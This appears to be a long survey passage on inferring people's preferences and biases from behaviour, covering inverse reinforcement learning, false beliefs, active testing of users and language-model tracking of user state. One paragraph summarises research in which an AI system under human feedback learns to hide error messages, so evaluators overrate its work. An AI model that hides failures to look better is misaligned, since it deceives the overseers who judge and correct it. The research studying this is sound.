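### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the implausible explanation that a person reliably does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

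Some useless explanations are simpler still. One assumes that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and that their planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Under this explanation, the person never makes a mistake. Written as a program, it needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour. Every other explanation must contain that information too, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behaviour.

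An explanation that people would accept probably needs much more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to specify the size of this bias for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

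Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and useless explanations are either close in length to the sensible one or shorter, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. It is only a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than these. Somebody could also design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program, but they would need to know the right explanation already.

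Separating a person's aims from their mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from observation. Examples are "people seldom do the opposite of what they want" and "regret suggests a mistake". They are normative because calling an action a mistake implies a standard for how the person should have acted. The 5% chance of anti-rationality in the example above was one such assumption.

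The result therefore rules out inferring aims from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a few weak assumptions might still be enough. It is easy to exclude the explanation that a person is anti-rational, but harder to decide between ordinary explanations, such as whether someone who buys snacks every night enjoys them or lacks the self-control to stop.

### What remains unknown when the planner is known

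If the assistant knows that a person is noisily rational, and knows β, it can rule out the opposite reward. Some ambiguity remains, because noisily rational behaviour stays the same under exactly two kinds of change to the reward. Skalse and colleagues showed this in 2022, and Skalse and Abate (2024) restate it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

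The first is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action a leads from s to s′, and the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a person at their desk can make tea there or walk to the kitchen, which offers coffee and water. Set Φ to 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

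| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea at the desk | 5 | 5 |
| Walk to the kitchen | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Make coffee in the kitchen | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Drink water in the kitchen | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |

Walking and then making coffee is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the first reward and 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8 under the second. Under both rewards, tea is worth 5, and in the kitchen coffee is worth 6 more than water. Every choice therefore has the same probability under both, although the first reward describes a coffee lover who dislikes walking and the second describes someone who enjoys the walk and gets nothing from the coffee.

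The second kind of change moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. If a coffee machine works half the time, a person who gets 10 points when it works and 0 when it fails will use it as often as someone who gets 5 points whether it works or not.

Neither change affects how policies rank in the situation the assistant has observed, so an assistant that only recommends actions in that situation can ignore both. The changes matter when the assistant alters the situation. For example, fetching the coffee would please the person described by the first reward but deprive the person described by the second of a walk. Repairing the machine would help only the person who cares whether it works.

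Observing the person under different conditions can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) first counts how many parts of the reward behaviour leaves undetermined. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent facts. The 10 numbers left free, one per situation, correspond to how good it is to be in each situation overall. Behaviour reflects only the combination of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads.

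A second discount factor can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the person is in a hurry and γ falls to 0.5. Under the first reward, the walk followed by coffee is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, less than the tea, so with β = 1 they would walk 27% of the time. Under the second reward, it is still worth 8, so they would walk 95% of the time. Changing the consequences of actions could also distinguish the rewards, for example if the kitchen door were often locked.

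Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can be recovered, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two such conditions if they are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that any change to the reward other than adding a constant would change behaviour in at least one of them. Their version of the noisily rational person also gets a small bonus for varied behaviour, which makes almost no difference to the numbers above. Under further assumptions, a known deadline can also be enough to recover the reward, because future rewards matter less as the deadline approaches.

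The theorem assumes that the person's reward is the same in both conditions and that the assistant knows both discount factors. If no single reward fits both sets of behaviour, at least one assumption is wrong. If the conditions are too similar, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an anti-rational person with the opposite reward would behave exactly as this person does in each condition.

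### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate compare the true reward with the one an assistant would infer from the person's behaviour using the wrong planner. Their measure is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at most 1. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading. Rewards of 1 for tea and 2 for coffee are far from rewards of 100 and 200, but they rank the drinks in the same order. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close to −0.01 and 0.01, but the order is reversed.

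They conclude that very mild errors in the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In an invented example, a person chooses 1 point now as often as a larger reward 50 steps later. If their discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be worth about 13 points (1/0.95⁵⁰). An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.97 would infer about 4.6 points (1/0.97⁵⁰), so it would wrongly decline to give up 8 points to provide that reward immediately.

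Large errors on this measure are not always harmful. Because the measure ignores the size of a reward, reversing a barely noticeable preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites some encouraging evidence from experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong planners led to large errors in the reward but more accurate planners reduced them.

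An assistant can also be wrong about the form of discounting. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with k = 1. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes a step later. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

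−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An assistant that assumed a constant discount factor would probably conclude that the person had joined by mistake or enjoyed paying for memberships.

Modelling the discounting correctly does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the best policy. It is also unclear whether an assistant should help such a person exercise, as they planned, or go home, as they later prefer, and choosing between the two requires another normative assumption.

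### False beliefs

A person can also act against their own interests because they have a false belief about the world. In Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme, such beliefs are part of the planner, but they are worth separating from other errors because the assistant can often correct them with information.

Suppose someone comes into a cold room and sets the thermostat to 28°C. They may want the room at 28°C, or they may want it at 20°C and wrongly believe that a higher setting heats the room faster.

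| What the person wants | Their own belief about the thermostat | Starting probability | P(sets it to 28°C) | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28°C | Correct | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 20°C | Higher settings heat faster | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20°C | Correct | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An assistant that assumed everyone understood thermostats would start with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 for the two temperatures, and would end up 83% sure that the person wanted 28°C. The assistant in the table thinks this only 26% likely. When the room reaches 20°C, 90% of people who want 20°C would turn the heating down, as would 5% of those who want 28°C. If the person turns it down then, the 26% falls to 2%. But if the person leaves before the room warms up, the assistant has to rely largely on its starting probabilities, including its estimate of how common the misunderstanding is.

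Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), inferring preferences while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) concerns wrong internal models of how actions change the world, such as the thermostat one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues cite both as evidence that learning how people fall short of the best action can improve estimates of their reward. They also point out that both treat the person's policy as fixed, so neither covers someone who learns how the thermostat works.

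False beliefs also affect the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and their choices determine the reward it learns to maximise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened. The paper assumes that an evaluator forms a belief about the hidden part and is more likely to choose the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief.

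In one of their examples, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −4 and a hidden one −5 (invented values), because hiding a failure makes it harder to fix. An evaluator who sees no error message thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the system never tried the installation, which is worth 0. The expected value of seeing no error message is therefore −1, so with β = 1 the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 95% of the time. If they had seen everything, they would have preferred it only 27% of the time. A training method that assumes they saw everything will reward the system for hiding errors.

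Lang and colleagues prove that this problem is general when what evaluators see is fully determined by what happened. Compared with a truly optimal system that does not look optimal, one that only looks optimal must make evaluators overestimate its performance more, sacrifice real performance so that they underestimate it less, or do both. An example of such a sacrifice is producing long, unwanted logs to prove that an installation succeeded.

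Knowing the evaluators' beliefs helps but does not always remove the ambiguity. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the system suppressed error messages, and evaluators consider both equally likely. Their choices then reveal only the average value of the two cases. An average of 6 fits values of 7 without suppression and 5 with it, but it also fits 1 without and 11 with. The second pair of values would encourage the system to suppress messages. In four tests with simulated evaluators, modelling their beliefs led to the best policy in three, whereas standard training failed in all four. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

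When no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the estimated value of what the system did. This is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's conclusion, but it covers errors in only one part of the model and assumes that the evaluator's choices are otherwise noisily rational. The error in the estimated value can also be many times larger than the error in the beliefs if the situation is close to ambiguous.

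### Learning people's biases from data

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that an assistant could learn the planner from data. An obvious way is to observe people in tasks where their aims are known. Suppose people who are told to total every row of a budget accidentally omit 10% of the rows, and in their own budgets they omit 30% (invented figures). If they make accidental omissions at the same rate in both, the share of rows they leave out deliberately must satisfy

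share + (1 − share) × 0.10 = 0.30,

which gives 22%. About three-quarters of the omissions in their own budgets are then deliberate.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the planner and the reward in two separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work of this kind that assumes either that the planner is close to noisily rational or that examples with known rewards are available for learning it.

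This reply shows that designers don't have to specify every bias in advance. Someone still has to supply the known aims or the near-rational starting point, so it does not show that behaviour alone reveals the planner. The budget calculation also assumes that people are as careful with assigned work as with their own money. If they are more careful with their own money, the calculation underestimates how many omissions are deliberate.

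### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice, which gives an assistant another way to tell them apart from aims. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who sees a person's actions but not the resulting rewards. They first assume only that the person has "no regret", meaning that the person's average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero.

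In that case the observer can learn which action is best but little else. Someone who watches thrillers every night might enjoy all films equally or dislike everything except thrillers, and has no regret in either case. This may be enough for choosing what to recommend. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that copies the person's previous choice loses at most 1 point more in total than the person does.

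The observer can learn more if the person gradually becomes noisily rational. If someone chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the observer estimates that a thriller is worth ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25 points, more than a comedy, and a comedy 0.69 more than a documentary. The person's early experimentation distorts these shares, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks as they see more choices, if the person's errors fade quickly enough and the person keeps choosing every option often enough. The guarantee is weaker when some options are rarely chosen. Similar guarantees for two other measures of error are still conjectures.

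*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that the behaviour of people who are still learning can distinguish between possible rewards that fixed behaviour cannot. For example, someone who tries one documentary and never watches another reveals more about their taste for documentaries than someone who never tries one. It also found that assuming a learner's behaviour was fixed made the inference worse, while modelling the person as a learner usually worked well even if the model got the details of the learning process wrong.

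These results show that temporary mistakes need not prevent an assistant from learning what someone wants. They do not cover lasting mistakes, because the favourable theorem assumes that the person's estimates eventually become correct. If someone never discovers how the thermostat works, the method will treat their high settings as a preference.

### Using what people know about people

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. This suggests that ordinary knowledge of human psychology could supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, but argue that their theorem applies to human observers too. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone.

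They illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. An observer could normally tell which aim she has by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if the observer already assumes a good deal about how people act on what they want.

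The appeal to psychology does show that people can manage the problem in everyday life, and it gives designers somewhere to look for useful assumptions. But observers can agree about a person and still be wrong, and they do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant built on one group's assumptions could mistake another group's deliberate choices for errors and try to correct them.

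## Can the assistant learn more by testing the person?

Many of the ambiguities so far arose because the assistant only observed what the person happened to do. It can also act in order to learn from the person's response. For example, if a self-driving car does not know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention, it will learn very little by keeping its distance, but it can edge towards that lane and see whether the driver slows down.

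### What a test is worth

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(z) log₂ b(z), summed over every state z.

Entropy is measured in bits. With two states, a 50–50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The *expected information gain* of a move is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the person's response, with each possible response weighted by its probability.

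Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 if the car edges over, and a distracted driver does so with probability 0.2. If the car stays in its lane, those probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.05. The car's initial probability that the driver is attentive is 0.5.

| Car's move | Driver's response | Probability of response | P(attentive) afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
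|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges over | Slows down | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Edges over | Keeps speed | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Stays in lane | Slows down | 0.075 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Stays in lane | Keeps speed | 0.925 | 0.49 | 0.999 |

The expected gain from edging over is

1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.40 bits,

compared with about 0.007 bits from staying in the lane.

Information is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. If the car already assigned a 99% probability to the driver being attentive, edging over would still yield an expected 0.02 bits of information. But even if the driver kept their speed, the probability would fall only to 93%. A car that changes lanes whenever the probability exceeds 90% would do so after either response, so it would have no reason to test the driver. A full POMDP solution accounts for this because it counts information as valuable only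 when that information leads to greater rewards later.

### Nudging drivers

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that tests drivers in this way. Solving the full POMDP was impractical, so the car maximises its expected information gain plus a weighted reward for ordinary driving goals such as avoiding collisions.

The car predicts reactions by modelling each driver as maximising their own reward. The researchers learned this reward from demonstrations in a driving simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The testing car nudged into the driver's lane on a motorway, braked in front of the driver, or inched into an intersection. The researchers compared it with a passive car that updated its belief in the same way but did not try to provoke a reaction.

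Eight people drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person encountered both cars, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. On average, the two cars assigned a probability of 0.66 to the driver being attentive when the driver was watching the road, and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The testing car's estimates were significantly more accurate than the passive car's in both conditions, although the paper shows the size of this improvement only in graphs.

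The result supports the basic idea, but the comparison favoured testing. The passive car stayed still at the intersection, for example, so drivers had little to react to. Playing a phone game is also an extreme form of distraction. One of the test statistics is above 3,000, which suggests the analysis counted many moments from the same drive as separate evidence and so overstated its certainty.

The test is most dangerous when the driver is distracted. In these cases, the car's collision-avoidance reward made it back off by returning to its lane, braking less or reversing out of the intersection. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, though they note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that probing also beat passive learning in driving simulations,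 but it makes the same assumption that the driver's state stays fixed.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that someone misperceives the results of their own choices. Their simulated user faces a *multi-armed bandit* problem, choosing repeatedly among options that each have an unknown chance of success. The user has a probability distribution over each option's success rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every result. To choose, the user draws a random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest value. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours promising options but still sometimes tries uncertain ones.

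A biased user reasons in the same way but sometimes mistakes a failure for a success, or a success for a failure. The observer sees only the choices and does not know the options' true success rates.

Suppose first that the bias is fixed. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, its perceived rate is

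ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

In one of the paper's simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so true rates of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 become perceived rates of 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really have the second set of rates. The proof goes round by round:

1. Both users start with the same beliefs about the options, so their first choices have the same probabilities.
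2. Whichever option they choose, both perceive a success with the same probability. For the biased user this is the distorted rate, and for the unbiased user it is the true rate.
3. Every record of choices and perceived results is therefore equally likely for both users after one round. The same record gives them the same beliefs, so their next choices also have the same probabilities, and the argument repeats.

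The observer cannot see the perceived results, but the equality still holds when they are left out. Both cases therefore produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so any rule that correctly flags the biased user 80% of the time will also wrongly flag the unbiased user 80% of the time.

If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the perceived rate is 0.8 − 0.5μ, which falls as μ rises, so the worst option seems best. The user will come to favour it, and an observer who assumes the user is unbiased will infer that it is the best option.

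In simulations, two standard classifiers and an estimate of the best possible rule all had an accuracy of 0.500, give or take 0.003, on records of up to 800 choices. The theorem guarantees this result, so the simulations are mainly a check that the program matches the mathematics. An observer who also saw the true results could tell the users apart. Biechy and colleagues suggest that data from many users of the same options might reveal the true success rates, so that only a few ambiguous users would need testing. This approach could still fail without some limits on what the options might be like.

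### Exposing confirmation bias with forced failures

In the paper's model of confirmation bias, users always recognise a success, but the more they expect one, the less often they notice a failure. If they expect an option to succeed with probability e, they notice at most C(1 − e)ᵖ of its failures, where C and p are constants and p > 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, someone who expects a 50% chance of success notices at most 25% of failures, and someone who expects a 90% chance notices at most 1%.

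This can keep the user choosing an inferior option, because overlooking its failures raises their expectations of it, and higher expectations lead them to overlook more failures. The paper proves that, under a condition on the user's starting beliefs about the other options, there is some chance that this will continue forever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time.

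The proposed test makes a favoured option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user starts as though they had seen it succeed five times and fail once, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects success 5/22 (23%) of the time. In the paper's main test, the two alternatives have expected success rates of 33% and 38%, so the unbiased user will probably switch. A biased user who perceives all 16 failures as successes expects success 21/22 (95%) of the time and will probably stay.

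In the forced version of the test, the observer makes the user pick the option every time. In the free version, the user chooses, but the option fails whenever they pick it. The table shows results when half of the users have a strong bias.

| Accuracy of the test | Rounds, forced choices | Rounds, free choices | Failures for an unbiased user, forced | Failures for an unbiased user, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
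| 75% | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 16.6 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 16.1 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The paper proves that 260 forced rounds are always enough for the last row, far more than the 16 needed in practice. The free version takes longer but causes fewer failures for unbiased users, because they soon try something else. Biased users who keep returning would experience nearly all 27.

The simulated bias was extreme. With C = 0.01 and p = 2, a user who expects success 83% of the time notices about one failure in 3,600. With C = 3, the user at first notices about 8% of failures, and the forced test takes 18 rounds and the free test 34. With C = 4, the user at first notices only about 11% of failures, but the free test is already impractical, as it does not reach the target within 600 rounds. Biechy and colleagues cite evidence that people give more weight to favourable feedback,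 but that is a much weaker claim than that people miss almost every failure.

The impossibility proof covers fixed biases, but the successful test is for confirmation bias. Watching alone might also reveal confirmation bias, so the paper does not show that testing is necessary to detect it.

Forced failures cannot reveal some fixed biases. If v is 0, a biased user always recognises a failure but sometimes misses a success. Biased and unbiased users then perceive every forced failure correctly, and the paper proves that no pattern of forced failures can distinguish their behaviour. Forced successes could, because only the unbiased user would recognise all of them, but the paper does not study this. If v is above 0, forced failures do distinguish the two users, but nobody has calculated how many are needed.

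### A language model as observer and user

Biechy and colleagues also gave the records to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When the input contained only the choices, the model's accuracy was between 0.488 and 0.507, as the theorem requires. When the input also showed which results the observer had forced to fail, accuracy levelled off at 0.68 with forced choices and 0.55 with free ones, over as many as 256 rounds.

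The model's confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. In the best case, after 50 forced rounds, it gave a randomly chosen biased user a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one 92% of the time. With free choices, the best figure was 77%. The model picked up much of the evidence but put the cut-off between "biased" and "unbiased" in the wrong place. Further calibration might fix this.

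In another experiment, the same language model played the user. It always reported successes correctly but sometimes reported a failure as a success. When the researchers gave it an option's track record, it misreported failures more often as its confidence rose, up to 35% of the time at a confidence of about 83%.

This seems to agree only weakly with Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, although they say the agreement is close. With the published fitted values, the model predicts an error rate of at most about 14% across the tested range. The observed rate also peaked before the highest confidence tested, whereas the theory requires it to approach 100% near certainty. None of these experiments involved humans, so they show what the test can do if people are like the simulated users, but not whether they are.

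### Gentler tests

An assistant can often get useful evidence without causing a failure. The table applies the formula for expected information gain to possible tests, starting from a 50–50 belief each time. Most of the probabilities come from examples in earlier sections, but those for the confidence question and the answer after a hint are newly invented.

| Observation | Hidden states compared | Probability in each state | Expected gain (bits) |
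|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts another suggestion | High trust and high self-confidence, or less of both | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0 |
| Says they are sure of their own answer | High trust and high self-confidence, or less of both | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Answers correctly after a hint | Has mastered the skill, or has not | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Answers correctly without help | Has mastered the skill, or has not | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.40 |
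| Answers an easy question correctly | Higher or lower ability | 0.98 and 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Answers a medium question correctly | Higher or lower ability | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Lets the robot lift a water bottle | High or low trust | 0.71 and 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Lets the robot lift a wine glass | High or low trust | 0.86 and 0.05 | 0.56 |

A direct question is often the easiest test, but people cannot report what they have not noticed. Someone with confirmation bias may sincerely say that an option rarely fails. The assistant could instead show them the record of failures and see whether their choice changes.

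Unaided trials suit practice exercises better than urgent work because the person gets no help during them. If the assistant can vary the difficulty, the most informative questions in these trials are those with a difficulty midway between the two ability levels it is comparing.

Mistakes do more harm when a test has high stakes. Of the tests in the table, the wine glass is the best measure of trust, but letting the robot try the can of fish still gives about 0.21 bits and risks four points instead of nine. An assistant can also pay particular attention to the person's choices when the stakes are already high, instead of raising the stakes for a test.

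Each kind of test also needs its own observation model, as do the prompted and spontaneous glances that Feng distinguishes. A person may refuse a suggestion because an earlier test annoyed them. Testing at random times would help designers separate this effect from a real difference in trust.

### When people act to inform the assistant

People who know an assistant is drawing conclusions from their actions may choose actions that help it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example shows how much this could matter. After two blocks, one shape needs two more at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

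Suppose the person wants the shape with two side blocks, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. The person places a block at the side. A robot that reads this literally, as a step towards the goal and nothing more, reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time. The probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

so the robot still thinks the other shape is likelier. It puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started with a block on top, the wrong shape would have resulted as well. Below a starting probability of one-third, the person has no way to get the shape they want, however rationally they act.

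A robot can do better if it assumes that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wants the other shape could just as easily avoid confusion by placing a block on top, so a block at the side signals that the person wants two side blocks. If both parties reason this way perfectly, one action reveals the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this strategy is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

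The benefit depends on how reliably people send these signals. With the robot's rationality parameter set to 1, the paper's formulas imply that a side block raises the 20% to 71% if the person's β is 5, but only to 31% if β is 1. The researchers tested the method on the block-building example by computation, without human participants.

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that relying on people to teach is fragile. Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with both answers equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass. When someone takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A robot that expects teaching becomes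 certain, and it will be wrong half the time when the grass is allowed and the person isn't teaching.

They prove that this difference holds in every game where the person and robot share the same payoff. Wrongly assuming that people are teaching leads to results no better, and often worse, than wrongly assuming that they aren't. The proof compares three pairs:

- A literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that person.
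- With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't.
- A literal robot with a person who teaches therefore does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal person.

The second step assumes that people's attempts to teach do not make things worse.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. Half of them knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. The literal robot inferred which colours were safe slightly more accurately than the teaching-based robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The standard teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of these people. Simulations suggest that this variation between people explains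 some, but not all, of the teaching-based robot's poor performance.

A model can be better at predicting a person's actions but worse at inferring their hidden state. In an example from Milli and Dragan, one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but assigns the true hidden states a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148, after correcting a misprinted exponent). The first model is better at predicting an action that only one kind of person takes. That action reveals the person's state under either model, so predicting it better doesn't improve the inference.

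Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot which treats actions as signals responds more readily to people and so gives them more control, even if its model is inaccurate. This helps someone who knows the signals, but the robot may respond to signals that someone who is just doing the task didn't intend to send. Until there are tests with people, the literal reading seems the safer default where a wrong inference would be harmful, perhaps with a direct question when the evidence remains ambiguous.

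People may also act to hide their preferences. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. An observation model fitted before people knew how an assistant worked could therefore become wrong once they found out.

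### Consent, fabricated outcomes and burden

These results make honest testing difficult because people should know that an assistant may test them, but knowing this can change how they respond. One compromise is to ask in advance for general consent, for example to occasional exercises without hints, and then give the exercises without announcing each one. The observation model should then be fitted to data from people who gave the same consent. Asking a direct question avoids most of the difficulty because the person can see what the assistant is asking and can decline to answer.

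On a public road, the driver in the next lane has not agreed to be tested and may not be a customer of the company doing the testing. Sadigh and colleagues did not study whether people would accept being tested this way, and they acknowledge that some may react badly.

Forced failures also mislead people about the world. Biechy and colleagues base their own test on such failures, but they say that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited in practice, and that safe evaluations need consent, low stakes and evidence that people can verify. This would rule out the test as they simulated it, and would also rule out a robot failing on purpose to lower someone's trust. A real failure, or an accurate record of past ones, could provide similar evidence without deception, but the paper's figures do not measure how well that would work.

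The researchers acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for ordinary use. They recommend that the assistant stop testing once the expected information no longer justifies the burden. As an example with invented values, suppose a budget row is missing, and the assistant scores 1 point for the right response and 0 for the wrong one. Asking the person would reveal whether the omission is a mistake, but the interruption would subtract 0.1 points. If the assistant is 55% sure that the omission is a mistake, asking raises its expected score from 0.55 to 0.90. If it is 95% sure, asking lowers the expected score from 0.95 to 0.90, so it should not ask.

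The harm from a wrong result matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of users are biased and a test correctly classifies 95% of both biased and unbiased users. About a third of the users it labels as biased would then be unbiased. Some of them may prefer an option because they know something the assistant doesn't, and trying to correct them would make their choices worse.

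## Can language models track a user's state from conversation?

The observation models so far cover a short list of possible actions, such as accepting or dismissing a suggestion, but conversation has no such list. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The user may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping. Nobody could write out a table with the probability of every such sentence in every state.

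A language model can supply these probabilities. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can assign a probability to any message given any context, such as "this user is worried about side effects". It can also describe the user's state in words without calculating these probabilities.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the model writes a description of the user's state and revises it after each message. Luo and colleagues' PUMA system works mainly this way. Its prompt contains the previous description, the assistant's last move, notes on how this user tends to react, and the new message. The model returns a record with the user's current stage, a number from 0 to 1 for the remaining uncertainty, and entries to add, change or delete.

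The prompt tells the model to perform Bayesian updating, and Luo and colleagues derive the update from mathematics whose exact solution matches the Bayes filter. But in the prompts they print, the model simply writes down the new state and its uncertainty. The system also blends a forecast with what the new message suggests, with a fixed weight of 0.35 on the forecast. Under Bayes' rule, the forecast would count far more after a vague "okay" than after "I stopped taking the pills yesterday".

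A written description of the user's state can include details that a fixed list of states leaves out, but the model may later treat a guess in it as fact. If the model writes "worried about side effects" after one ambiguous message, the next prompt contains that description but not the alternatives, which the model has to think of again.

Another design has the model score several candidate states. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write up to three possible needs, such as wanting praise or a balanced analysis of the user's situation. For each need, they instruct the model to act as a user with that need, then measure the probability it assigns to the message the user actually sent.

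Chattopadhayay and Halder keep all the probabilities in a separate module, which runs the Bayes filter and shows the language model only the resulting belief. They do this because a language model's output depends on the wording, order and length of a record. When a person's state is fixed, the order of their actions should not affect the belief, so swapping the order would directly test whether a language model updates as Bayes' rule requires.

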